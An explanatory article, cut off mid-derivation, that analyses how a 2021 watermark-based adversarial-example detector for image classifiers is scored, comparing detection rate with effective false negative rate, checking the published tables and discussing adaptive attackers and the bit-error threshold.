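# Scoring adversarial-example detectors: detection rate, effective false negative rate and the bit-error threshold

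## How a watermark detector guards a classifier

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a label such as "stop sign" or "tabby cat" to a picture. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, to change the classifier's output. An adversarial-example detector runs before the classifier and either accepts an input, which then goes to the classifier, or rejects it as attacked.

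Researchers score adversarial-example detectors by counting how many attacked inputs the detector rejects, how many it accepts that go on to do damage, and how many harmless inputs it rejects. The results depend heavily on the choice of images, the attacker's knowledge and the detector's settings. The running example here is a detector from *A Watermarking-Based Framework for Protecting Deep Image Classifiers Against Adversarial Attacks*, which Chen Sun and En-Hui Yang of the University of Waterloo presented at a computer vision workshop in June 2021. Their method hides secret bits in an image and later checks whether the bits have survived.

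### Adversarial examples and detectors

A formal definition appears in the work of Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Universal Detection of Adversarial Examples via Pseudorandom Classifiers*. Let $C$ be the classifier and $x$ an ordinary image. An altered image $x' = x + \delta$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

$$C(x') \neq C(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon.$$

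The second condition caps the size of the change. With $p = \infty$, no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. With $p = 2$, the cap applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so one pixel may change a lot if the others hardly change.

An attack is a procedure that searches for such an $x'$, and the search can fail. An attacked image is whatever the procedure returns, and it is an adversarial example only if the classifier's output has changed. Treating every attacked image as an adversarial example causes much confusion in scoring detectors.

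Zhu and colleagues divide defences into those that try to classify adversarial examples correctly and those that detect them and refuse to classify them. Detection doesn't require retraining the classifier, but unlike a classifier on its own, it can leave an input without an answer. A factory camera can take another picture after a rejection, but a moving car may not have time. Since the classifier receives only the inputs that the detector accepts, it makes sense to measure the two together. *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples* (2017) does so by reporting classification accuracy on accepted inputs alongside the share of attacks detected.

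Many detectors before Sun and Yang's looked for traces of the attack in the image itself. One common design trains a second network to tell ordinary images from adversarial ones. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that one such network, trained on attacks of one size $\epsilon$, could not detect attacks of another size, especially smaller ones. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten published detectors. Six did significantly worse than previously believed even against an attacker who made no attempt to fool a detector, and attacks designed with the detector in mind defeated all ten. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the properties researchers had thought were intrinsic to adversarial examples are not.

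### A mark placed in advance

Sun and Yang concluded from this that attacks may leave no common trace. Their detector checks whether a mark placed in the image beforehand is still intact, instead of trying to recognise an attack.

The mark is a semi-fragile watermark, a hidden signal that survives the changes a system permits and breaks under others. The permitted change (the system's benign processing) is resaving the image as a JPEG at a quality factor of 50 or more, on a scale of 1 to 100. An encoder writes the watermark using secret information that the detector also has but attackers do not. The method is "proactive" in the terms of *Proactive Schemes* (Asnani, Yin and Liu, 2026) because it adds a signal to the input ahead of time, whereas a "passive" method works on the input as it comes.

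This defense works only if the encoder watermarks each image before an attacker can reach it. Sun and Yang think this is reasonable for quality-control cameras in factories and for the cameras and sensors of self-driving cars, where the device could embed the bits as it takes the picture. Marking at capture is technically plausible. Lab Manager's *Outsmarting Deep Fakes* reports that Pawel Korus at NYU Tandon replaced a camera's usual photo development steps with a neural network that adds manipulation-sensitive marks as the picture is taken.

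The precondition rules out many uses, though. A website that classifies photographs from strangers receives images with no watermark. The detector would read essentially random bits from such a photograph, find about half of them wrong, and reject it whether or not anyone had attacked it. The watermark also doesn't protect against tampering with the scene. If someone puts a misleading sticker on a road sign, the camera photographs the sticker, the encoder watermarks the photograph, and the detector reads every bit correctly.

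### Blocks, coefficients and quantisation

The watermark sits in the numbers that a JPEG file stores. JPEG converts a picture's red, green and blue values into one brightness channel (luminance) and two colour channels. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8×8 pixels and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites a block's 64 pixel values as 64 coefficients, each giving the strength of one pattern. JPEG lists the coefficients in a zigzag order that runs roughly from low frequency to high. Coefficient 0 gives the block's average brightness, the next few give slow changes across the block, and the last ones give fine detail.

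Compression comes from quantisation. JPEG divides each coefficient $d(i)$ by a step size $Q(i)$ and rounds to the nearest integer:

$$D(i) = \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{d(i)}{Q(i)}\right).$$

The file stores $D(i)$, and a program that opens the file multiplies it by $Q(i)$. With a step of 10, a coefficient of 64 is stored as the integer 6 and restored as 60. The quality factor determines the table of 64 step sizes, and a lower factor means larger steps and a coarser picture.

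### Embedding the bits

Sun and Yang chose where to hide the watermark by measuring where an attack does the most damage. They applied FGSM, a standard attack described later, and collected the changes it made to the coefficients of 100,000 luminance blocks. The changes averaged about zero, and their energy was concentrated in the low frequencies, particularly in the first 16 coefficients in zigzag order, so those 16 became the candidate positions.

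In each luminance block, the encoder uses a secret key to pick 5 of the 16 coefficients. There are 4,368 ways to do this, so the choice takes 13 bits of key per block. One of the five keeps its value as a reference, and the other four carry one watermark bit each. A 480×360-pixel image has 2,700 blocks, so it holds 10,800 watermark bits.

To write a bit, the encoder quantises the carrying coefficient with the step size that belongs to quality factor 50, which gives an integer $D_{50}$. It then sets the last binary digit of that integer, the digit that makes it even (0) or odd (1):

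$$D_{50}^{wm} = 2\left\lfloor \frac{D_{50}}{2} \right\rfloor + E, \qquad E = r \oplus w.$$

Here $w$ is the watermark bit, $r$ is a reference bit, and $\oplus$ is "exclusive or", which gives 0 when the two bits agree and 1 when they differ. To get $r$, the encoder also quantises the reference coefficient, using that coefficient's quality-50 step, and takes the second-last or third-last binary digit of the resulting integer. Another secret bit, the switch bit, determines which digit it takes.

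The method encodes the watermark bits indirectly, through $r$, to hinder attackers who know how it works. If the last digits held the bits directly, an attacker could keep the watermarked image's bits at all 16 candidate positions and alter everything else, without learning which positions mattered. Mixing in a digit from a secret position makes this harder but not impossible, as one of Sun and Yang's own attackers demonstrates.

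Finally, the encoder puts the image back into its original format. It multiplies the new integer by the quality-50 step size and quantises the result again with the image's own table, so that the file keeps a single set of step sizes. Sun and Yang assume that the original step sizes are strictly smaller than those of quality factor 50, which holds for images of reasonable quality. Watermarking one ImageNet image took them about 0.3 seconds in Python on a single 4.5 GHz processor.

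### Reading them back

The detector knows the key, the switch bit and the watermark bits that ought to be there. It quantises the five selected coefficients of each block with the quality-50 steps, takes the last digit of each carrier as its estimate $\hat{E}$, reads an estimate $\hat{r}$ from the reference coefficient, and recovers the watermark bit as

$$\hat{w} = \hat{E} \oplus \hat{r}.$$

The detector then compares all the recovered bits with the originals. The share of wrong bits is the bit error rate (BER). The detector accepts the image if the BER is at most 0.01, a bit-error threshold that Sun and Yang set empirically, and rejects it otherwise. For the 480×360 image, it accepts up to 108 wrong bits out of 10,800. Sun and Yang derive from a property of rounding that an image left unchanged after watermarking should have no wrong bits.

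After accepting an image, the detector forwards the version it has just quantised rather than the file it received. Rounding to the coarse quality-50 steps erases small alterations in the selected coefficients, so an attack too weak to change the watermark bits may also become less effective before the image reaches the classifier.

Suppose a coefficient has an original value of 80, a quality-50 step of 16 and a step of 10 in the image's own table. Dividing 80 by 16 gives the integer 5. If the watermark bit to hide and the reference bit are both 0, then $E = 0$, and the encoder changes 5 to 4, which stands for a value of 64. Saving with the image's own step of 10 turns 64 into 60. The detector divides 60 by 16, gets 3.75 and rounds to 4. Because 4 is even, it correctly recovers a 0. The table shows the effect of three different shifts that an attack might add to the stored value of 60.

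| Coefficient | Value | Value ÷ 16 | Integer read | Last digit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After embedding, before saving | 64 | 4.00 | 4 | 0 | correct |
| After saving with step 10 | 60 | 3.75 | 4 | 0 | correct |
| Attack adds 3 | 63 | 3.94 | 4 | 0 | correct |
| Attack adds 20 | 80 | 5.00 | 5 | 1 | bit error |
| Attack adds 32 | 92 | 5.75 | 6 | 0 | correct |

Any value between 56 and 72 reads as 4. The small shift stays inside that range and leaves no error. The shift of 20 lands on an odd integer and produces one. The shift of 32 is the largest in the table, yet it moves the coefficient by two whole steps, from one even number to the next, and the bit comes back right. (An attacker who saves the picture again with step 10 rounds 63 to 60 and 92 to 90, which alters none of these readings.)

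If this is the coefficient for average brightness, adding 20 to it brightens every pixel in the block by 2.5 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Common attacks can change pixels by much more than that.

Damage to the reference coefficient has a wider effect. Suppose its integer is 9, or 1001 in binary, and the switch bit points to the second-last digit, so that $r = 0$. If an attack raises the integer to 10, or 1010, the detector reads $\hat{r} = 1$ and all four watermark bits in the block are inverted. If the attack lowers it to 8, or 1000, the detector still reads $\hat{r} = 0$ and the change has no effect on those bits. Any one bit is therefore weak evidence about what happened to an image, so the detector relies on the number of errors over thousands of bits.

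### The attacks and the attackers

Sun and Yang tested the detector against three well-known attacks. All were targeted, meaning that the attacker picks a wrong label in advance (here at random) and tries to make the classifier output it.

- FGSM, the Fast Gradient Sign Method, takes one step: it moves each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that brings the classifier's output closer to the wanted label.
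- PGD, Projected Gradient Descent, pursues the same aim in many smaller steps while keeping every pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value.
- CW, named after Carlini and Wagner, looks for the smallest overall change, measured with $p = 2$, that still produces the wanted label.

Sun and Yang ran FGSM with $\epsilon$ at 2, 4 and 8 intensity levels and PGD at 8. CW has a confidence setting instead of a cap like $\epsilon$, and they set it to 0, which yields the faintest changes. They regarded this as the worst case for their detector, since faint changes break few bits.

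What the attacker knows matters as much as the choice of attack. The attackers in these tests know everything about the classifier, including its parameters, but not the secret key or the watermark bits. Sun and Yang also describe a "black-box" attacker who knows neither the classifier nor the defence, but report no results for one.

The static attacker knows the classifier but is unaware of the detector. Sun and Yang gave this attacker some help. The attack works on unrounded pixel values, because rounding them could accidentally damage the watermark and inflate the detector's score. It treats image resizing as part of the classifier, so the attacked image keeps its original dimensions. It also saves the result with the original image's step sizes.

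Saving an image as a JPEG also weakens an attack, because quantisation rounds away part of the alteration. The type 1 adaptive attacker therefore uses a method by Richard Shin and Dawn Song for making changes that survive JPEG compression, but does not specifically try to preserve the watermark.

The type 2 adaptive attacker computes an ordinary attack and then adjusts the coefficients so that the last three binary digits at every candidate position match those of the watermarked image. Three digits are enough because the watermark uses the last digit of the carriers and the second- or third-last digit of the reference. The attacker cannot tell which 5 of the 16 positions are in use, but it needs no key because it preserves them all. The detector therefore accepts every such image, but the image may no longer fool the classifier because matching the digits undoes so much of the attack.

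### The test images

Sun and Yang drew 1,000 pictures at random from the 2012 validation set of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and used them to attack one pretrained classifier, ResNet50V2. They kept a picture only if ResNet50V2 labelled it correctly both before and after watermarking, and otherwise drew another.

Selecting only pictures that the classifier labels correctly is useful because any change of label after an attack is then an error caused by the watermark. This selection also leaves out the harder pictures. ResNet50V2 gets only 67.00% of the full validation set right in Sun and Yang's setup, so about a third of the set could not have entered the sample. Pictures that a classifier gets wrong, or only just right, might behave differently under attack. With 1,000 pictures, each one accounts for 0.1 percentage points in any rate that Sun and Yang report.

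### What the watermark costs

Sun and Yang used the entire validation set and three classifiers to test how watermarking affects classification when nobody attacks. Top-1 accuracy is the share of pictures for which the classifier's first choice is right.

| Classifier | Top-1 accuracy, original | Top-1 accuracy, watermarked | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 67.00% | 66.51% | 0.49 |
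| MobileNetV2 | 70.85% | 69.63% | 1.22 |
| InceptionV3 | 76.85% | 76.66% | 0.19 |

The average loss in accuracy is 0.63 percentage points, or 0.49 for top-5 accuracy, which counts a picture as correct if the right label is among the classifier's first five choices. This loss applies to every picture the system handles, whether or not it has been attacked. Sun and Yang call the effect insignificant, which seems fair for most purposes. However, MobileNetV2 loses about six times as much as InceptionV3, so anyone using another network would want to measure the loss.

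Sun and Yang measured the watermark's visible distortion as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the average squared change in the pixels with the largest possible pixel value, on a logarithmic scale where higher means closer to the original. The PSNR was 39.34 ± 1.13 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of about 2.8 intensity levels out of 255. They describe the distortion as imperceptible and much smaller than the adversarial alteration, and illustrate this with an FGSM attack at $\epsilon = 8$. But their weakest attack, FGSM at $\epsilon = 2$, changes no pixel by more than 2 levels before the attacker saves the picture, so by this measure the watermark alters the image more than that attack does. The classifiers still work on watermarked images because the watermark isn't designed to mislead them.

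### Later work

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an independent re-test or extension of the system. Sun (2021) submitted the work as a master's thesis in September 2021, under the same title and with the same accuracy figures in its abstract. Two papers with similar titles cover other methods. *Watermarking-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Chen and Zhang, 2021) presents a separate defence, and *Can Image Watermarking Efficiently Protect Deep-Learning-Based Image Classifiers?* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2023) analyses a method for protecting intellectual property.

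Other work has continued the underlying ideas. *Proactive image manipulation detection via deep semi-fragile watermark* (2024) uses a learned watermark that survives benign processing but breaks where someone has tampered with the picture, so it can be used to locate the altered pixels. *DeepForgeSeal* (2025) is part of a line of work that applies semi-fragile watermarks to deepfakes. Zhu and colleagues' detector, which defends classifiers, also depends on a secret key, but it uses the key to scramble the input on arrival, so nobody has to mark the image beforehand. However, it needs specially trained classifiers, whereas Sun and Yang's detector can be placed in front of an existing one. None of these works retests Sun and Yang's detector, so its published rates rest on one group's tests with 1,000 pictures and a single attacked classifier.

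## Two rates from the same attacked images, and why one is not enough

Sun and Yang compute two rates from one set of attacked images. The detection rate (DR) is the share of images that the detector rejects. The effective false negative rate (EFNR) is the share that the detector accepts and that change the classifier's output. The two rates can rise together. In their tests of the CW attack, a better-prepared attacker raised the DR slightly and the EFNR more than fivefold.

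### Four outcomes for an attacked image

The detector either accepts or rejects an attacked image, and the attack either changes the classifier's label or doesn't. The label counts as changed if it differs from the one the classifier gave the watermarked image before the attack. The detector doesn't forward rejected images to the classifier, so for those the comparison uses the label the classifier would have given.

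| | Output changed | Output unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Detector rejects | $R_c$: rejection stops a harmful attack | $R_u$: rejection removes a harmless image |
| Detector accepts | $A_c$: the attack succeeds | $A_u$: the attack fails anyway |

Let each symbol stand for a number of images, and let $N$ be the total. Then

$$\text{DR} = \frac{R_c + R_u}{N}, \qquad \text{EFNR} = \frac{A_c}{N}.$$

The ordinary false negative rate is the share of attacked images that the detector accepts, whatever they go on to do:

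$$\text{false negative rate} = \frac{A_c + A_u}{N} = 1 - \text{DR}.$$

To get from one rate to the other, we need the harmful share $h$, the part of the accepted attacks that changes the output:

$$h = \frac{A_c}{A_c + A_u}, \qquad \text{EFNR} = \frac{A_c + A_u}{N} \cdot \frac{A_c}{A_c + A_u} = (1 - \text{DR}) \times h.$$

If a detector rejects 80% of attacked images and half of the remainder change the output, the EFNR is 0.20 × 0.5, or 10%. If the detector rejects every attacked image, $h$ is undefined and the EFNR is zero.

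Since $h$ can't exceed 1, the EFNR can't exceed 1 − DR. This gives a quick check on any published table that lists both rates. If the EFNR in a row is greater than 1 − DR, the row contains a misprint, the two rates come from different images, or "detection rate" is used in another sense.

The two rates fill only the two accepted cells of the four-cell table. For example, Sun and Yang report a DR of 34.1% and an EFNR of 4.7% for the static CW attack, in which the attacker knows the classifier but not the detector. Out of 1,000 attacked images, that means 341 were rejected and 659 accepted. Of the accepted images, 47 changed the classifier's output and 612 did not. Dividing the 341 rejected images between $R_c$ and $R_u$ would require running the classifier on them too.

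*Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples* uses accuracy on accepted inputs to measure detection followed by classification. This accuracy is closely related to the harmful share. Every image in Sun and Yang's sample had the right label before the attack, so accuracy on accepted images is $1 - h$, which is 92.9% for static CW.

### A slip in the published definition

Sun and Yang define the detection rate as the percentage of attacked images "accepted by the detector as benign images", but they almost certainly meant "rejected". They add that the rate reflects the watermark's sensitivity to attacks, and a sensitive watermark breaks easily, which leads to rejections. They also describe the detector as effective against attacks, with detection rates of 99.7% to 100%. Under the definition as written, those rates would mean that the detector accepted nearly all the attacked images.

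DR must mean the share of attacked images rejected, because the EFNR cannot exceed the share accepted. For PGD by the type 2 adaptive attacker, who preserves the digits that carry the watermark, the paper lists a DR of 0.0% and an EFNR of 1.5%. If DR meant the share accepted, the detector would have accepted none of the 1,000 images, yet 15 would have been both accepted and harmful. With DR as the share rejected, the detector accepted all 1,000, and 15 of them changed the output.

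The static CW row doesn't reveal the mistake, because its figures are also possible under the printed definition (34.1% accepted and 4.7% harmful), so it helps to check a whole table. Readers who know the field would probably correct the definition without noticing, because "detection rate" normally means the share flagged. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019), for example, uses the term for how often its method classifies a sample as adversarial.

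Sun and Yang's abstract claims a "near zero (effective) false negative rate" for static and adaptive FGSM and PGD attacks. The word in brackets is essential, because the effective rate for these attacks is at most 1.5%, while the ordinary false negative rate is 100% against the type 2 attacker. The claim also leaves out CW, the attack that did the most damage.

### What the two rates show for the watermark detector

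The table below converts Sun and Yang's percentages into image counts, assuming each rate covers all 1,000 images. The figures depend on the bit-error threshold, which is 0.01 here. The type 1 attacker prepares for JPEG compression but not for the watermark.

| Attacker | Attack | DR | EFNR | Accepted | Accepted and changed | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | FGSM, ε = 2 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 3 | 2 | 67% |
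| Static | FGSM, ε = 4 and 8; PGD, ε = 8 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0 | 0 | none |
| Type 1 | FGSM, ε = 2 | 99.8% | 0.1% | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Type 1 | FGSM, ε = 4 and 8; PGD, ε = 8 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0 | 0 | none |
| Type 2 | FGSM, ε = 2 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Type 2 | FGSM, ε = 4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1,000 | 0 | 0.0% |
| Type 2 | FGSM, ε = 8 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% |
| Type 2 | PGD, ε = 8 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1,000 | 15 | 1.5% |
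| Static | CW | 34.1% | 4.7% | 659 | 47 | 7.1% |
| Type 1 | CW | 38.4% | 25.3% | 616 | 253 | 41.1% |
| Type 2 | CW | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1,000 | 0 | 0.0% |

Rows that cover several settings give the result for each setting separately. Every row passes the check.

The detector missed almost none of the static FGSM and PGD images. It missed three of the 1,000 images that FGSM produced at ε = 2. Two of those three changed the output, but a harmful share of 67% means little when it is based on three images. The detector missed none at the larger settings, although zero misses in 1,000 images is still consistent with a small true miss rate. It missed two images from the type 1 version of FGSM at ε = 2, one of them harmful. That difference of one image is too small to show that compression-resistant attacks are easier to catch.

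The type 2 attacker, who knows the detection method, did little harm across the four FGSM and PGD settings, even though the detector rejected none of the 4,000 attacked images. Only 20 of those images changed the classifier's output, 15 of them at the worst setting, PGD at ε = 8. Ranking threats by DR alone would still put this attacker first, because DR doesn't measure whether an undetected image changed the classifier's output.

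With CW, the detector accepts 47 harmful images from the static attacker and 253 from the type 1 attacker. The DR is misleading here because it also rises, from 34.1% to 38.4%, which makes the detector seem slightly better against the more capable attacker.

The EFNR rose because the harmful share of the accepted images rose from 7.1% to 41.1%. By the formula, that change alone would have raised the EFNR from 4.7% to 27.1%, with the DR still at 34.1%. The higher DR offset only a little of this increase. If the harmful share had stayed at 7.1%, the higher DR would have lowered the EFNR from 4.7% to 4.4%.

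Sun and Yang's explanation fits these numbers. CW at its lowest confidence setting changes an image barely enough to flip its label. Such small changes break few watermark bits, which keeps the DR low, and JPEG compression easily destroys their effect, which keeps the EFNR low too. The type 1 attacker accounts for compression, which requires distorting the image more. The extra distortion breaks more bits, so the detector rejects 43 more images, but 206 more get past it with the attack's effect intact.

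By DR, the detector handles the type 1 CW attacker best, then static, then type 2, but EFNR reverses this order. The EFNR ranking is the useful one for someone who relies on the classifier's answers, because each image in $A_c$ has a wrong label that the system goes on to use.

### Weaker attacks do less harm and are harder to detect

Roth and colleagues measured this trade-off directly with a very different detector, which adds random noise to an input and checks how the classifier's scores shift. The scores tend to move back towards the original label on an attacked image, but not on an ordinary one.

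Using CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, they weakened a PGD attack in two ways. They either lowered the cap on how far any pixel value could move, or kept each entry of the alteration with probability $q$ and set the rest to zero, so that $q = 1$ gives the full attack. As the attack grew stronger by either route, the undefended classifier's accuracy fell steadily and the detection rate rose.

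*Trace and Detect Adversarial Attacks on CNNs using Feature Response Maps* (2022) describes a detector that examines which parts of an image the network responds to. Similarly, this detector was more sensitive to attacks that changed the label and the network's confidence more drastically.

The pattern depends on the attacker. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) describes logit mimicry, an attack that bypasses Roth and colleagues' detector. An attack built to look normal to a particular detector can be both strong and hard to detect, so the trade-off is best treated as a tendency among attacks not tailored to the detector.

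Sun and Yang justify the EFNR with the same trade-off. They argue that an attacker can sometimes get past the detector by making a smaller alteration, but that this also weakens the attack, and that an image that leaves the output unchanged shouldn't count as a miss. The last point is sound. The trade-off is a claim about how quickly harm falls as the alteration shrinks, and type 1 CW gives it little support. Of the 616 type 1 CW images with alterations faint enough to pass the detector, 253 still did damage.

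It helps here to define the attack success rate $S$ as the share of all attacked images that would change the output if the detector accepted everything:

$$S = \frac{R_c + A_c}{N}.$$

An attacked image counts toward the EFNR only if it changes the output and goes undetected, so the EFNR can't exceed $S$ or 1 − DR. A very weak attack has a low $S$, and a very strong one usually has a low 1 − DR, so the EFNR is usually small at both extremes. Any high EFNR is therefore likely to occur at intermediate strengths, where an attack can be strong enough to change the output but faint enough to escape detection.

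An EFNR measured at one strength may therefore be far below the worst case. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of defences, gives an example in which researchers looked for the peak. They adapted CW to attack both a CIFAR-10 classifier and its detector, and at the most successful strength about 25% of the crafted images caused a wrong label and escaped detection. Nearly all of the images fooled the classifier, so the detector still caught roughly three quarters of them at that strength.

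Sun and Yang did not run such a search. Their weakest FGSM attack, at ε = 2, already produces a DR of 99.7%. If FGSM has a dangerous range against this detector, it probably lies below ε = 2, where they report no results. There may be no such range, because a one-step attack that weak might rarely change a label.

For CW, the lowest confidence setting is a sensible worst case for the DR. The EFNR could easily be worst at a higher setting, where the detector would reject more images but more of the accepted ones would keep their effect. The step from static to type 1 also brought more distortion, more rejections and far more harm. Tests at several confidence settings would show whether 25.3% is near the peak or well below it.

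### How much of the protection comes from rejection

The EFNR can be low for reasons other than detection. The attack may never have worked, or the attacker may have ruined it when saving the picture. In this system, the detector's quality-50 rounding of accepted images may also erase the attack, and the EFNR then counts this as a success for the detector as a whole.

For static CW, the counts show that rejection was not the main protection. Rejection stopped at most 341 attacks, while 612 of the images the detector accepted failed to change the output. Sun and Yang cite the conversion to JPEG as a significant reason for the low EFNR. An unprotected classifier that received the same JPEG files would also have had that benefit.

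The two published rates also put limits on $S$. Somewhere between none and all of the rejected images would have changed the output, so

$$\text{EFNR} \leq S \leq \text{EFNR} + \text{DR}.$$

For static CW this puts $S$ between 4.7% and 38.8%, so the attacker could have changed fewer than four in ten outputs even if every image had been accepted. The range for type 1 CW is 25.3% to 63.7%. For a type 2 attack the DR is zero and $S$ equals the EFNR, so rejection contributed nothing to the good result.

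For static PGD, and for static FGSM at ε = 4 and 8, the detector has its best scores, a DR of 100% and an EFNR of 0%. The share of these attacks that were dangerous could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because the detector would get the same scores whether all of them were dangerous or none were.

Running the same attacked images through three versions of the system would separate these possibilities:

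| Version | Rounding to quality-50 steps | Rejection | Share of attacked images that change the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | off | off | $S_0$ |
| Rounding, with every image accepted | on | off | $S$ |
| Full system | on | on | EFNR |

Rounding causes the drop from $S_0$ to $S$, and rejection causes the drop from $S$ to the EFNR. Sun and Yang report only the bottom row. They could compute the other two rows without new attacks, using only the classifier and the files they had already made.

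Consider two hypothetical systems that each have an EFNR of 2%. In the first, the attacks change 90% of outputs with the classifier alone, 85% after rounding and 2% in the full system, so the detector accounts for nearly all of the reduction. In the second, the figures are 90%, 3% and 2%, so the owner could drop the watermark, round every incoming image and be almost as well protected. A third system could have the same EFNR because the attacks change only 2% of outputs even without a defence, in which case the EFNR is no evidence that its defence works.

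The comparison would be particularly informative for the type 2 attacker. Sun and Yang attribute the low EFNR to the quality-50 rounding and the attacker's matching of digits, which together essentially undo the attack. If the matching is mainly responsible, the attacker has ruined the attack before sending the image, and $S_0$ will be about as low as the EFNR. If the detector's rounding is mainly responsible, $S_0$ will be much higher.

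The rounding alone may not achieve much. As the paper describes it, the step acts only on the five selected coefficients in each luminance block and leaves the other 59, along with both colour channels, unchanged. But the selected coefficients are among the low-frequency ones where FGSM concentrates its changes, so the test is needed to determine which consideration matters more.

Roth and colleagues need little space to report each classifier's accuracy on attacked images without the defence alongside the detector's results. On ImageNet, Inception V3 gets 76.5% of ordinary images right and 7.2% of those attacked with PGD. Their detector flags 99.6% of the attacked images and 1.9% of the ordinary ones. A reader can see from this that most of the attacks the detector catches would have fooled the classifier.

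Their PGD attack changed ImageNet pixels by no more than 2 levels out of 255, yet it cut the accuracy of all five ImageNet classifiers they tested to between 5.7% and 7.2%. Sun and Yang used PGD at 8 levels, so their static PGD attack would probably have fooled an unprotected classifier too, and in that case the 1,000 rejections prevented real errors. This evidence is indirect, and Sun and Yang would still need to measure the attack's effect on an unprotected classifier, because their attacks aimed at randomly chosen labels and the attacked images were then JPEG-compressed, both of which make the attacker's task harder.

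A fourth run on unattacked watermarked images would also be worthwhile. Rounding alters an image slightly, and that alone might change the label of an image the classifier only just gets right. Such an image would count as a successful attack in the EFNR. With 1,000 images, one or two such cases would be enough to produce the 0.1% and 0.2% figures in the FGSM results.

A system arguably deserves credit whenever an attack fails, whatever the reason. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, object that the usual curve for a detector, which plots its two kinds of error against each other at every threshold, does not reflect a system's robustness to attacks. They argue that in deployment an attack succeeds only if it both affects the prediction and evades detection, so they count only such attacks as successes.

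This is right for the owner of a finished system, because a failed attack does no damage and it hardly matters which component made it fail. But which component stopped the attack matters a good deal to someone deciding whether to install a detector. That person is choosing between $S_0$ and the EFNR, and has to weigh the difference against having to watermark every image and losing some to rejection.

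### Which changes count as harm

Sun and Yang's attacks each aimed for a particular wrong label, but the EFNR counts an accepted image as harmful after any change of label. If an attack meant to turn "tabby cat" into "fire engine" produces "Persian cat" instead, it has missed its target, but the image still adds to the EFNR if the detector accepts it.

Malinin and Gales defend this way of counting from the system designer's point of view. The designer doesn't know whether an attacker has a target, let alone which one, so any attack that affects the prediction may count as a success. That seems the right choice for a safety measure. It also makes the EFNR at least as high as the share of attacks that both pass the detector and produce the intended label.

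This caution is limited, because the counting rule changes which results qualify but not the attacks themselves. ImageNet's standard task has 1,000 labels, and getting an image classified under one chosen at random is usually harder than getting it classified under the nearest wrong label. An attacker who accepts any error can often alter the image less, which breaks fewer watermark bits. The sample contains no attacks of that kind, so the reported EFNR may understate what such an attacker could achieve, even though it counts every error that the targeted attacks caused.

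The rate also counts all label changes equally, even though misreading a stop sign as a speed limit sign could kill someone and confusing two breeds of cat is only a nuisance. It depends only on the label, so an attack that cuts the classifier's confidence from 99% to 51% without changing its first choice counts as harmless. That is fair for a system that acts on the label alone, but a car that brakes only when the classifier is at least 90% sure of a stop sign would need a stricter definition of "changed" that includes such drops in confidence.

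### Harmless images that the detector rejects

The EFNR does not count an accepted attacked image as a miss if the image does no harm. Neither rate makes a corresponding adjustment when the detector rejects a harmless attacked image. These rejected images, $R_u$ in the four-cell table, raise the DR as much as dangerous ones do, and the EFNR does not count them.

Their number follows from the run that keeps the rounding and accepts every image:

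$$\frac{R_u}{N} = \text{DR} - (S - \text{EFNR}).$$

If a detector had a DR of 100% and an EFNR of 0%, but $S$ were 30%, then 700 of every 1,000 rejected images would have received the right label. Some evaluations avoid this issue by leaving out failed attacks. *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021), for example, scores its detector only on images whose label the attack had changed, so its rates apply only to successful attacks.

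Whether such a rejection is a mistake depends on the system. A bank may want to know that a photograph of a cheque was doctored even if the software read the amount correctly. The rejection is then a useful warning. In a moving car, the system may discard a correct answer when there is no time to get another.

An attacker can also cause such rejections on purpose. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) studies a text attack that adds words to a passage so that a detector flags it while the classifier still labels it correctly. In the paper's scenario, a website sends flagged posts to human moderators, who find that the classifier was right. The moderators lose time and gradually lose confidence in the detector, and the company might eventually switch it off. Rusert found that the attack greatly reduced the accuracy of several detectors, while the classifiers stayed as accurate as before or improved.

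The watermark detector is open to a cruder version that requires no knowledge of the classifier or the secret key. The limit for a 480×360 picture is 108 wrong bits. If the secret bits are an even mix of zeros and ones, painting over a block makes about two of its four bits wrong on average. Painting over 56 of the 2,700 blocks, a patch of 64 by 56 pixels in one corner, would therefore usually be enough. The classifier would still label most of these pictures correctly, but the detector would reject them first. If someone did this to every image, the system would classify almost none of them, yet the detector would score a DR close to 100% and an EFNR close to zero.

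## What the bit-error threshold does to attacked images

The worst result in Sun and Yang's tests came from the type 1 CW attacker, who got 253 of 1,000 harmful images past the detector at a bit-error threshold of 0.01. Their remedy is to lower the threshold, so that fewer wrong bits are enough to reject an image. Lowering it to 0.0025 reduced the EFNR from 25.3% to 5.8%, but it also made the detector less tolerant of watermarked images that had only been recompressed more than once.

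### Why a lower threshold can't raise the EFNR

Suppose an attacker has already made $N$ images. The detector reads the watermark in image $i$ and finds a bit error rate $b_i$, which doesn't depend on the threshold. At threshold $t$ it accepts the set

$$A(t) = \{\, i : b_i \leq t \,\}.$$

For a stricter threshold $s < t$, any image with $b_i \leq s$ also has $b_i \leq t$, so $A(s)$ lies inside $A(t)$. Lowering the threshold can therefore remove images from the accepted set but never add any.

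Let $H$ be the set of images that change the classifier's output if the detector accepts them. The detector rounds accepted images in the same way at every threshold, so $H$ doesn't depend on the threshold either. It follows that

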